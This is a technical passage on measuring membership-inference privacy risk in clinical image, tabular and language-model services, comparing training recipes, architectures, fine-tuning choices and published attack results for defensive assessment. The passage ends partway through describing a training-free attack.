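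A ratio near 1 can also come from a model that has learned almost nothing. With a weight decay of 0.05, the ratio was 1.00 and test accuracy was 18.9%. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore recommend reading the ratio together with test loss and accuracy.

The ratio of test loss to training loss can miss a few badly exposed patients. Suppose a model has a training loss of 0.121 and a test loss of 0.165, and has memorised 32 of its 32,000 training patients. If it would otherwise have had a loss of 3 on each of their scans, memorising them lowered the average training loss by only 0.003. That raised the ratio from about 1.33 to 1.36, a change too small to notice.

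Rahmani and colleagues prefer the accuracy gap as an indicator because the scale of a loss gap (test loss minus training loss) depends on the loss function. They attacked more than 1,000 models with the same architecture and found that both gaps predicted the TPR better than test accuracy did, although models with the same accuracy gap or the same loss gap still differed up to tenfold in TPR. The dependence on the loss function matters less to a developer comparing versions of one service, which would normally share a loss function. The accuracy gap is still worth recording, but on CIFAR-10 most of the difference between recipes was visible in the confidences.

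A developer can reasonably reject a training recipe for a high loss ratio before training any shadow models, but a low ratio is not enough to approve one.

### Worst case or likely case

Jebreel and Sánchez think that attacks on overconfident models substantially exaggerate the threat. In their view, services in sensitive fields need high accuracy and strong regularisation, so the models most vulnerable to membership inference are also the least suitable for release. If they are right, testing a well-regularised model would show the likely risk, while testing a fully fitted model would show a worst case that competent developers avoid.

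Jebreel and Sánchez seem too optimistic about what developers notice. On CIFAR-100 and Purchase-100, the standard models were slightly more accurate on new data than the regularised ones, so a developer choosing between the two recipes by test accuracy would have released the one that leaked about five times as much. On CIFAR-10, the overconfident models were only half a percentage point less accurate. Jebreel and Sánchez also warn that scarce data, unequal classes and changes in the population can weaken the protection, and all three are common in medicine. Still, they are right that a result from a model trained for 100 epochs without dropout is weak evidence about a service fine-tuned for ten epochs with strong regularisation.

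"Worst case" can also refer to the attack. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, distinguish an audit mode, in which the tester tunes the attack using the true membership labels, from an attack mode, in which the attacker has to tune it on other data. Either mode can be used on a fully fitted or a well-regularised model. An assessor who reports a worst-case figure should state whether it comes from longer training, a better-informed attacker, or both.

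The dispute matters less once the release model exists. The assessor should test the exact checkpoint that users will query, because results from any other checkpoint describe a different model. If the developer plans to retrain, the assessor should also test a longer run to get an upper figure for the risk. For the image service, this could mean testing a model trained for 30 epochs as well as the 10-epoch release model. The upper figure shows what could happen if a later team trains for longer without repeating the assessment, but it is not a forecast and does not cover a team that also removes the dropout.

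The longer run needs its own shadow models, also trained for 30 epochs. Training 256 of them would take as much extra compute as 768 training runs of the release model. Using 64 would reduce this to 192 runs but make the attack noisier. Checkpoints saved at epoch 10 of the 30-epoch shadow runs may not be suitable for attacking the release model, because many recipes, including the fine-tuning recipe of Jebreel and Sánchez, raise the learning rate and then lower it over the planned length of the run. After 10 of 30 epochs, a model's parameters may still be changing substantially, whereas those of a model planned for 10 epochs have settled. The configuration sheet should therefore record the learning-rate schedule.

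*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes another use for saved checkpoints, an audit that compares a canary's score in the finished model with the scores of similar images in an early checkpoint. At that stage the model has learned general patterns but has not yet memorised individual records, so the similar images' scores better indicate how a non-member would score. The developer can easily save checkpoints, but an outside attacker would rarely have them.

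### Shadow models that do not match the release model

Training shadow models for too long can make a leaky model look safe. Suppose the assessor trains them for 10 epochs, matching the release model, and that a member's IN values centre on 5 and its OUT values on 3, all variances are 1, and the release model gives 5. LiRA's ratio is then e², or about 7.4, in favour of membership. If the assessor trains the shadow models for 30 epochs instead, the centres might move to 8 and 3.5. The release model's value of 5 is now closer to the OUT centre, and the ratio falls to 0.034, or about 29 to 1 against membership, so the attack misses the member even though they are just as exposed as before.

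Shadow models trained too briefly tend to cause the opposite error, because the release model is then more confident than the OUT models even on images it never trained on, so the attack wrongly flags more non-members as members. A high count of false alarms among the held-out images would reveal this error, and comparing training and test losses would reveal either error.

Small differences in other settings may matter less. In Salem and colleagues' *ML-Leaks* experiments on shopping records, halving the shadow model's batch size, number of hidden units and regularisation reduced the attack's precision only from 0.89 to 0.86, and doubling them reduced it to 0.82. These figures come from balanced tests and do not measure how many members the attack would identify at a very low FPR.

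Augmentation had a larger effect at low FPRs. Rahmani and colleagues attacked a model trained with the CIFAR policy, a standard set of image changes. The attack was up to five times as strong when the shadow models used the same changes, so an assessor who left them out would have understated the risk. But when the target used all their augmentation techniques together, matching shadow models made the attack weaker. They suggest that heavy random changes are hard to reproduce and hide how difficult each image is. The assessor should therefore first train shadow models that match the target's augmentation. If that augmentation is heavy, the assessor should also train a second set with plain training and report the stronger attack.

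The last mistake is to choose the stopping point using the images that will serve as non-members. If the image service's accuracy were 95%, its measured accuracy on 8,000 images would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The best of ten independent results would typically be 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is roughly 30 more images classified correctly. The model makes similar mistakes in successive epochs, so the real number would be smaller. But an FPR of 0.1% allows only 8 false alarms, so an attack that mistook even a few of these extra images for members would need a higher threshold, which would lower the measured TPR.

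## Architecture, model size and pre-trained starting points

The configuration sheet describes the image service's network in two entries, ResNet-18 and ImageNet parameters, but these cover several choices that can affect leakage separately. They are the number of parameters relative to the amount of training data, the type of model (convolutional network, transformer or collection of decision trees), whether training starts from pre-trained parameters, and how many of them the developer changes. Experiments that compare "architectures" often vary two of these choices at once, which probably explains some of the disagreement about whether larger models leak more.

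### How extra parameters can expose members

*Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) makes the clearest theoretical case that more parameters increase the risk from inference attacks. It analyses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of a record's features, with one parameter per feature. When there are more parameters than training records, many sets of weights fit the records exactly, and the method studied picks the set with the smallest weights.

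1. For a member, the model returns exactly the value recorded in the training data, including any random noise in it. Adding parameters does not change how widely these outputs vary.
2. For a non-member, the output depends on the weights alone. The more parameters there are, the smaller the weights that fit the data, so the outputs for new records gather closer to zero.
3. An attacker who knows a record's features, but not its recorded value, can therefore flag it as a member if the output is far from zero.

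The table applies their formula to a case where the noise is as large as the signal and far more features are available than the model uses. Advantage is the best possible attack's TPR minus its FPR.

| Parameters per training record | Variance of outputs for members | Variance for non-members | TPR | FPR | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 0.32 |
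| 11 | 2 | 0.2 | 61% | 11% | 0.50 |
| 101 | 2 | 0.02 | 83% | 3% | 0.80 |

Above two parameters per record, exposure rises towards certainty. Ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, increased exposure in this setting because it reduced the variation for non-members more than for members. Tan and colleagues found the same effect of size in simulations of three more complex models, but left tests on large-scale image recognition to others.

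The original LiRA experiments on CIFAR-10 tested plain convolutional networks with 16, 32 or 64 filters and Wide ResNets of width 1, 2 or 10. In both families, the larger networks were easier to attack. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so the widest Wide ResNet had about a hundred times as many parameters as the narrowest.

### Why other comparisons find little effect

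Smaller differences in size seem to matter much less. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, trained two sizes of ResNet, a convolutional network, and two sizes of Swin, a transformer. All four used the same recipe of 300 epochs with MixUp and CutMix and reached over 99% training accuracy. The table gives the LiRA results.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10 TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUC | CIFAR-100 TPR at 0.1% FPR |
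|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 87.2% | 0.645 | 3.15% | 56.3% | 0.943 | 23.75% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 87.1% | 0.667 | 3.33% | 56.5% | 0.938 | 21.25% |
| Swin-T | 27.5 million | 86.3% | 0.738 | 3.68% | 60.0% | 0.976 | 28.52% |
| Swin-S | 48.8 million | 86.4% | 0.739 | 3.75% | 59.0% | 0.964 | 31.02% |

ResNet-101 has 80% more parameters than ResNet-50, but the TPR was only 0.18 points higher on CIFAR-10 and was 2.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. The larger Swin had a slightly higher TPR on both datasets, but most of these differences are no bigger than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues tested five architectures in *ML-Doctor* and found no relation between a model's size and its exposure to attack.

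These findings are compatible with the LiRA experiments. A hundredfold difference in model size can have an effect that does not show up when sizes differ by less than a factor of two. The *ML-Doctor* architectures also differed in design, and Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on balanced test sets instead of TPR at a low FPR.

Extra parameters expose members only if training uses them to fit individual records. *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2022) shows this for neural networks. Widening a network without changing anything else improved its predictions but made it leak more membership information. With early stopping as well, the wider network could match the narrower one's performance on new data while leaking less. The paper also proves a similar result for logistic regression with ridge regularisation.

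The ridge penalty helps in one proof and harms in the other, which suggests that neither proof reliably predicts its effect on a particular service. In the linear regression, every feature carries some of the signal, whereas in the logistic regression a few features carry all of it, and the model can use the many weak ones to fit noise without spoiling predictions for new records. The neural-network experiments used an attack that compares the loss with a threshold, so it is less certain whether early stopping protects the most exposed records of a wide network equally well.

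Parameter count alone is a poor guide to the image service's risk. ResNet-18 with ten outputs has about 11.2 million parameters, or 350 for each training image. If the linear-regression formula applied, an attacker could identify 90% of members at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1.5%. The ResNet-18 that Jebreel and Sánchez fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had even more parameters per image, but LiRA identified 0.78% of its members at an FPR of 0.1%. Unlike the regression, their model did not reproduce every training label exactly. A developer should therefore measure both versions before choosing a smaller network for privacy, since the smaller one may be less accurate without being more private.

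### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so each early unit responds to a small area. A transformer divides the image into patches and uses attention, a calculation that lets every patch draw on others. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the transformers leaked more than convolutional networks of similar size on every measure. Model size does not explain the difference, because ResNet-101 has far more parameters than Swin-T but leaked less. The accuracy gap does not explain it either, because the transformers were still easier to attack when the gaps were equal.

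At a low FPR, however, the transformers' TPRs were only 1.1 to 1.5 times those of the matching ResNets, whereas the regularised recipe of Jebreel and Sánchez cut the TPR on CIFAR-10 to about a third. The gap between Swin-T and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was half a percentage point, and each network's TPR had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Training the networks with the same recipe is a fair control, but it does not show how much each would leak under the recipe its developer would choose.

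Whether a network is convolutional or a transformer also doesn't explain its measured risk well. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows many design details from transformers, though not attention. Zhang and colleagues attacked it, Swin-T and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a classifier trained on a shadow model's outputs. The attack was right 74.7% of the time on ConvNeXt-T, 69.0% on Swin-T and 63.9% on ResNet-50, although the three networks' test accuracies were within about a point of each other.

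To find out which details mattered, they turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T in 14 steps. After each step they measured how well an attacker could reconstruct training images from gradients, the update signals that participants exchange when several institutions train a model together. Three changes helped the attacker most:

- cutting the image into patches in the first layer;
- removing most of the activation functions, which are the non-linear steps between layers;
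- replacing batch normalisation, which rescales values using a whole batch of images, with layer normalisation, which uses one image at a time.

These features also increased the success of membership inference, though the evidence for this is less detailed. The image service does not share gradients, so the ranking of the 14 steps has little relevance to it. Zhang and colleagues say there is still no accurate theoretical explanation.

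They trained every classification network from scratch on small photographs. Most clinical developers would start from pre-trained parameters, in which case the type of network may matter less. The equation that Tobaben and colleagues fitted to classifier heads on a transformer also described heads on a ResNet-50 fairly well. It is still sensible for an assessor to require a new test when a developer replaces a ResNet with a transformer or ConvNeXt, even if accuracy, training data and epochs stay the same.

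### Tree-based models and rules for screening settings

Many clinical services work on tables of patient records instead of images, and their developers often use decision trees. A tree sorts records into final groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no questions. In a deep tree with small leaves, a leaf may contain a single patient. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, while XGBoost, a widely used program, adds trees one after another to correct the errors of earlier ones.

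Preen and Smith (2026), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, asked whether a developer could identify risky settings before training a model. They tried about 18,000 combinations of settings on small datasets, most of them medical. For each combination, they trained ten models on different random splits and ran LiRA with 100 shadow models. Combinations that leaked most on one dataset tended to leak most on the others, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.72.

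They then called a combination high-risk if the attack's AUC was in the top 20% for its dataset, and derived simple rules from one set of 1,776 intensive-care patients. The table gives the main rule for each model and its performance on five datasets not used to derive it. The last three columns cover the full set of rules, including some for rarer combinations.

| Model | Main rule for high risk | Mean accuracy | Flagged combinations that were high-risk | High-risk combinations flagged |
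|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Depth limit of 8 or more, minimum leaf size of 7 or less, and splits allowed in groups of 15 or fewer | 91.4% | 68–77% | 86–98% |
| Random forest | Depth limit of 4 or more, over 35 trees, and a random subset of features considered at each split | 95.2% | 80–87% | 87–95% |
| XGBoost | Depth limit of 4 or more, at least 13 trees, and a minimum child weight (which stops leaves becoming too small) of 3 or less | 94.1% | 76–92% | 78–94% |

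The accuracies overstate how well the rules work, because a rule that never flagged anything would be right 80% of the time. The last two columns are more informative, and their values are still good for rules that need no training or patient data. The usual default settings of all three models fall in the high-risk region.

Avoiding the flagged settings usually reduced model performance only slightly. For random forests on one dataset, it lowered the best diagnostic AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. Test accuracy was only weakly related to leakage.

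"High-risk" is a relative label, though, because some settings rank in the top 20% on every dataset, even one where none leak much. On the mammography data, for example, the attack's AUC against decision trees hardly exceeded 0.515 with any settings. Settings that pass the rules may still leak on a small or unusual dataset, and Preen and Smith stress that their method cannot certify a model as safe.

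A further check on the trained model takes little compute and is based on what statistical offices already do before publishing tables. It tests whether the model has too many parameters for its number of records, whether very few patients share an output, and whether the model almost completely rules out any class for some patient. When a model failed all three tests, LiRA had some success in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the measure. But the check caught only about half of the models on which LiRA succeeded.

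That test of the check is weak because any success above zero counted. LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 1% differed significantly from guessing in only 451 of about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model and settings. The datasets had at most a few thousand records, too few for such a low FPR. The rules are therefore most useful for discarding needlessly risky settings during tuning, so that the developer runs the compute-intensive attack on fewer candidates.

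### Training the last layer, a few layers or the whole network

A developer who starts from a pre-trained network can train only a new last layer, or head, and leave the rest unchanged. With adapters, the developer also trains a small number of extra parameters throughout the network. Full fine-tuning, which the image service uses, updates all of the network's parameters.

In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, the researchers compared all three on a ResNet-50 pre-trained on a large public image collection and then trained on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the choice makes no considerable difference to the strongest attacks, so developers should decide on usefulness alone. Their own figures for LiRA do not support this where full fine-tuning is concerned:

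| Training images per class | TPR at 0.1% FPR, adapters and head | TPR at 0.1% FPR, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15% | 42% |
| 256 | 8% | 13% |
| 1,024 | 3% | 7% |

At 1,024 images per class, LiRA identified more than twice as many members of the fully fine-tuned model. The difference was similar at an FPR of 10%, with TPRs of 33% and 18%. The table omits head-only training because its figures for the two larger sizes are identical to those given elsewhere for a different network and may belong to that network.

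The conclusion seems right for heads compared with adapters. On lymph-node tissue, the dataset closest to clinical images, the TPR at an FPR of 10% with 4,096 images per class was 14.8% for the head alone and 16.9% for adapters. The researchers did not report full fine-tuning on this dataset. They also tuned training settings by automated search, allowing up to 200 epochs for heads and 40 for adapters, so differences between methods may partly reflect training time.

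Training fewer parameters does not guarantee protection. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023) kept the pre-trained network fixed and trained only a border of pixels added to every input image. The border had 69,840 trainable values, or 0.08% of the number that full fine-tuning would change. Membership inference was still right 93% of the time on a set of face photographs. Leakage rose with more epochs and with less training data, as it does for whole networks. The chest X-ray heads of Askari and Golnari also leaked heavily after 30 epochs.

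### The pre-training data has its own members

The discussion so far has treated only the fine-tuning records as members. Pre-training records are members too, and they can also leave traces in the final service. Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, inferred the membership of pre-training records by querying only the fine-tuned model. Ordinary LiRA does not fit this task, because a model with ten clinical classes has no output for a pre-training label such as "dog". They instead trained a classifier to recognise the traces in the model's predictions for the new task.

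The attack worked on image and language models, and the tests included models fine-tuned with differential privacy. A privacy guarantee for fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning records, not the people in the pre-training data. The assessor's usual test does not cover them either, so it might find no leakage from the 32,000 clinical images while the pre-training records remained exposed.

For the image service this matters little to patients, because the ImageNet photographs are public. It would matter a great deal if the developer had started from a network trained on another hospital's scans. Testing that risk with shadow models would mean repeating the pre-training with and without the records in question, which requires the original data and resources few developers have. It is more practical to ask the supplier what data it used, whether it had permission to share a model trained on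 that data, and whether it ran a membership test. If the supplier cannot answer, the assessment should list the pre-training data as an untested risk.

### When the shadow models have the wrong architecture

Shadow models with the wrong architecture can shift LiRA's IN and OUT curves, as can shadow models trained for the wrong number of epochs. The attack then usually catches fewer members.

An attack often loses little power when its shadow models have a different architecture from the target. In the original LiRA experiments, an attack on a publicly available ResNet-34 trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images reached a TPR of about 5% at an FPR of 0.1% with ResNet-34 shadow models, and about 4% with ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 ones. With Wide ResNets, guessing a slightly wrong width or the wrong optimiser made almost no difference, but guessing the wrong data augmentation weakened the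 attack more.

The main result should come from shadow models that use the service's architecture, start from the same pre-trained parameters and train the same layers. The assessor knows the correct architecture, and an outsider may know it too or can try several networks. A smaller network would save compute, but it can lower the measured risk. In a service with 32,000 patients, a fall from 5% to 4% means 320 fewer patients identified, though the service is no safer. A result with mismatched models is worth adding only as an estimate for a less informed attacker.

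Testing a smaller network instead of the release model is a more serious mistake, because even a perfect attack would then measure leakage from a network that no clinic will query.

### Choosing for the image service

Suppose the developer is choosing between full fine-tuning and training only the last layer. The last layer of a ResNet-18 takes 512 numbers per image as input. For ten classes it has 5,130 parameters, or about one parameter for every six training images.

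Scaling the published TPRs at 1,024 images per class to 3,200 with the square-root rule gives a rough estimate of 4.0% for full fine-tuning and 1.7% for adapters, at an FPR of 0.1%. In a training set of 32,000, an attack would correctly identify about 1,280 patients as members after full fine-tuning and about 540 with adapters. Training only the last layer would probably give a figure close to that for adapters. But the estimate for the service's actual recipe, based on the ResNet-18 of Jebreel and Sánchez, was about 0.7% even with every layer trained. These experiments differ in network and pre-training data as well as regularisation, so a direct comparison is unsafe, but they suggest that a well-regularised full fine-tune can leak less than a poorly regularised partial one.

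Training only the last layer could also produce a less accurate model. In the transfer-learning comparison, accuracy was lower on the tissue images, which look unlike the pre-training photographs, than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet features may suit clinical images poorly for the same reason, and a loss of diagnostic accuracy harms patients too.

The developer can settle the matter by testing both versions:

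1. Compare the accuracy of the two versions on the 4,000 tuning images, then retrain each on all 32,000.
2. Attack each with its own shadow models, which train the same layers from the same ImageNet parameters.
3. Compare the TPRs at an FPR of 0.1% on the same 8,000 non-members.

The second attack adds little compute. Since the lower layers never change, the developer can run all 40,000 images through them once, store the results, and train 256 last layers on those results in a small fraction of the time needed for 256 full runs. This works only if training uses no random augmentation, or if the developer stores results for several altered copies of each image. Querying the model with flipped or shifted copies is less important here. Against last-layer models in the transfer-learning comparison, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 2% with 1,024 images per class, with or without these extra queries.

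If the last-layer and fully fine-tuned versions are equally accurate, the developer should release the one that leaks less, which will probably be the last-layer version. If full fine-tuning is clearly better at diagnosis, the developer can keep it and try stronger regularisation before giving up accuracy. The configuration sheet should name the exact base model and version and the layers that training changed. If a later team unfreezes the rest of the network, the configuration changes and the earlier result no longer applies.

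## When the service runs on a language model

The tests described so far often require retraining the model, sometimes hundreds of times. That is practical for a ResNet-18 and 32,000 images, but rarely for a service built on a large language model. Such a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and its maker has usually trained it on trillions of tokens. A developer who builds on it receives the finished parameters, or only an interface, and seldom learns exactly what the training data contained.

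Full access does not solve the problem either. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the order in which they were used. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training, but did not have the resources to repeat the 4 trillion before that.

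Suppose the developer of the image service also builds a service that drafts clinic letters. The developer has 40,000 past letters, one per patient and 400 tokens long on average, and as before trains on 32,000 and holds out 8,000. The letter service has two sets of members. The maker of the base model pre-trained it on web pages, books and code, often in a single pass, and the developer fine-tunes it on the letters for, say, three epochs. The two sets are exposed to very different degrees, and the assessor can properly test only the letters.

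### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model can store about its training data. They trained GPT-type models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. The amount stored grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached this limit. With more data, they memorised less of individual passages and relied more on patterns that many texts share.

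A model with 8 billion parameters could therefore store about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion tokens of pre-training data, that is 0.002 bits per token, or less than one bit for a text as long as a clinic letter. If the model is fine-tuned on 32,000 letters, the same capacity amounts to about 900,000 bits per letter. A letter of 400 tokens takes fewer than 8,000 bits to store in full, so even 1% of the model's capacity would hold every letter. Capacity limits what a model can memorise in pre-training, but it hardly limits what the model can memorise from a small private fine-tuning set, where the number of epochs and the fine-tuning method matter more.

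The constant is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in its own small models. The uncertainty makes little difference here because the two cases above differ by a factor of about a million.

Morris and colleagues predict from their results that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to infer reliably whether an average record was in the training data. The prediction applies only to the average record, because a passage that appears many times in the data or has very unusual wording can take up far more than its share of the model's capacity.

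### Strong attacks on pre-trained models

The best test of that prediction comes from Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 language models similar to GPT-2, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on texts from C4, a public collection of web pages. For each experiment they drew a pool of texts twice the size of the training set, trained 128 shadow models on random halves of it, and ran LiRA. Doubling the number of shadow models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. They used the loss on each text as the signal because it gave an AUC of 0.678, compared with 0.576 for the logit.

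In their main experiment they followed common practice, with one epoch and 20 training tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
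| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every model size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar figures at every size, since the data grew in step with the model. The capacity estimate of Morris and colleagues also implies similar figures, because it allows each of these models about 72 bits per text. The measured figures instead varied irregularly from one size to the next. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs may be partly responsible, and that other rules for matching data to model size might give steadier results. Until someone explains the variation, an assessor should not estimate one model's leakage from that of a slightly larger or smaller one.

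With the data fixed at 8.3 million texts, larger models consistently leaked more. This fits the capacity explanation, since capacity per text rises from about 4 bits in the smallest model to over 400 in the largest.

To test the effect of dataset size, Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-parameter model for one epoch on between 50,000 and 10 million texts. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 at both extremes. With little data, leakage was probably low because the model had barely trained. At 128 texts per update, one pass over 50,000 texts gives about 390 updates, after which the model still predicts members and non-members almost equally badly. With 10 million texts, the model has trained properly, but each text is a tiny part of the data and later updates partly overwrite its effect. A developer who tests a language model on a small sample for one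 epoch could therefore find little leakage and wrongly expect even less at full scale.

Extra epochs raised the AUC much more than changes in model size did. Two epochs on half the data exposed members more than one epoch on all of it, although both runs processed the same number of tokens. Over ten epochs on 7 million texts, the AUC of the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. When Hayes and colleagues trained the same model on only 524,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 from the thirteenth.

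In the runs on the larger datasets, the TPR at very low FPRs was sometimes lower after later epochs than after earlier ones, even as the AUC rose. More training made members easier to recognise on average but did not always produce more confident identifications.

### Which texts are exposed, and how reliably

Texts that the model saw late in training were generally easier to identify, as were longer texts and those with rare words. To measure how a document's effect fades, Banaei and colleagues inserted documents at known points in the 50-billion-token stage and scored them at every saved checkpoint. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept up to 82%. Yet early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model, because the learning rate fell steadily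 through this stage and early documents therefore had a larger initial effect.

Repetition counteracts the fading. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers several times, the average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. The TPR at an FPR of 1% was 6% for one copy, 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These figures are rough because each level had only about 100 non-members. Hayes and colleagues found almost no difference in AUC when they removed duplicates from C4, but deduplication removed only 4% of the texts, and AUC barely reflects a small group of heavily repeated ones.

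The result for a single text can also depend on randomness in training. Hayes and colleagues attacked 64 models that had trained on the same text, and repeated this for nearly 17 million texts. On average, the attack recognised a text as a member 54% of the time, with a standard deviation across models of 14 percentage points. The final version of their study, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, concludes that many of these decisions are statistically no different from a coin flip. One attack is usually weak evidence that a pre-trained model was trained on a particular document.

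### Recognising a text and extracting it

Extraction means getting a model to output its training text. It can do more harm than membership inference, because the attacker may learn the contents of a letter they have never seen. Researchers often treat both as signs of memorisation, but the records easiest to identify as training data are not necessarily the easiest to extract.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the texts LiRA identifies as members can also be extracted, using the 140-million-parameter model after one epoch. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. None of the members was practical to extract. The most extractable one had a probability of about one in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need some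 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

The attack got 287 of its 1,000 most confident predictions wrong, in a pool where half the texts were members.

Applying the extraction result to the letter service would be risky, because its model trains on each letter three times and has ample capacity to store it. Extraction and membership tests also measure different things, so passing one is not evidence about the other. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, point out that an extraction test needs a long enough opening passage as a prompt, while a membership test needs a candidate record.

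Morris and colleagues argue that output alone does not prove memorisation, because a model can produce predictable text that it never trained on. Clinic letters are full of standard phrases, so the assessment should compare how well the model completes training letters and held-out letters. If it completes both equally well, it has learned the template. If it completes the training letters clearly better, particularly the parts with names, dates and findings, it has memorised them.

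### Earlier negative results and misleading non-members

Before Hayes and colleagues, researchers mostly used attacks that need no shadow models. Duan and colleagues ran five of them on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, using text from the Pile, a public collection. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code. The researchers attributed the weak results to the large training set, the single epoch of training and the overlap between member and non-member texts. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in non-member scientific papers also appeared in the training data, as did 77% of those in non-member code, which makes members hard to distinguish from non-members.

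These results gave a fair picture of attacks that use little compute, but could not show that the models leaked nothing. Experiments by Hayes and colleagues on smaller models suggest that models do leak some information, which a strong attack can detect on average but can seldom trace to a particular text.

Other studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8 on pre-trained models, but many of them treated texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Duan and colleagues traced much of the apparent success to this difference in period, which also lets attacks succeed without querying the model. The model may also have seen the contents of a text dated after the cutoff, because new web pages quote and copy old ones and a developer may add recent data in later training stages. When Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for long passages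 from documents they believed to be unseen, they had to discard 156 candidates. An assessor without the training data cannot make this search, so the non-members they choose by date may include text the model has seen.

Banaei and colleagues avoided both problems by creating members themselves. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the one from the official training run, which was identical apart from the inserted documents. Training once on a document the model had never seen raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. In 85% of pairs, token probabilities rose more for the inserted document than for its partner.

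The attack's AUC depended heavily on what the attacker could compare the model with. It was between 0.52 and 0.57 without a second model, 0.603 with the checkpoint from before the final stage, which anyone can download, 0.745 with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 0.767 with the official run itself. Even then, the attack caught only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 16.5%, mostly because the attack caught 52% of members among short posts from a question-and-answer site. Among scientific papers, it caught 5.5%.

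Groups of documents were much easier to identify than single ones. With the official run as the comparison, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one document in each pair. The test needs non-members of the same kind as the members, because training on some papers also made papers the model never saw about 4% more probable per token. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 such unseen papers with posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly classified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time.

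### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on a private set exposes records far more than pre-training does, even after one epoch. Zhang, Bertran and Roth (2024), in *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference*, split three public datasets in half, fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters on one half, and held out the other as non-members. The fine-tuning sets had between 51,000 and 101,000 texts. They used part of the held-out half to train small models, in place of shadow models, that predict from the text alone how well the target would score it if it were a non-member. The attack flags texts as members when they score much better than predicted.

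Against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters after one epoch, this attack caught 7% of short news items, 19% of encyclopaedia passages and 37% of longer news articles at an FPR of 0.1%. A single loss cut-off caught 0.3% or less. Leakage rose with more epochs and, for most attacks, with model size. Zhang and colleagues compare their attack to a software unit test, because failing it shows a clear problem but passing it doesn't guarantee privacy.

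An attack that needs even less computation compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. The model has the most left to learn at these positions, so training raises the correct token's probability most there.

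1. Run the text through the fine-tuned model and the base model, and note the log-probability that each gives to every actual token.
2. Keep the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess was wrong.
3. At each one, subtract the base model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's.
4. Add up the increases, add up the decreases, and divide the first total by the second. A high ratio suggests a member.

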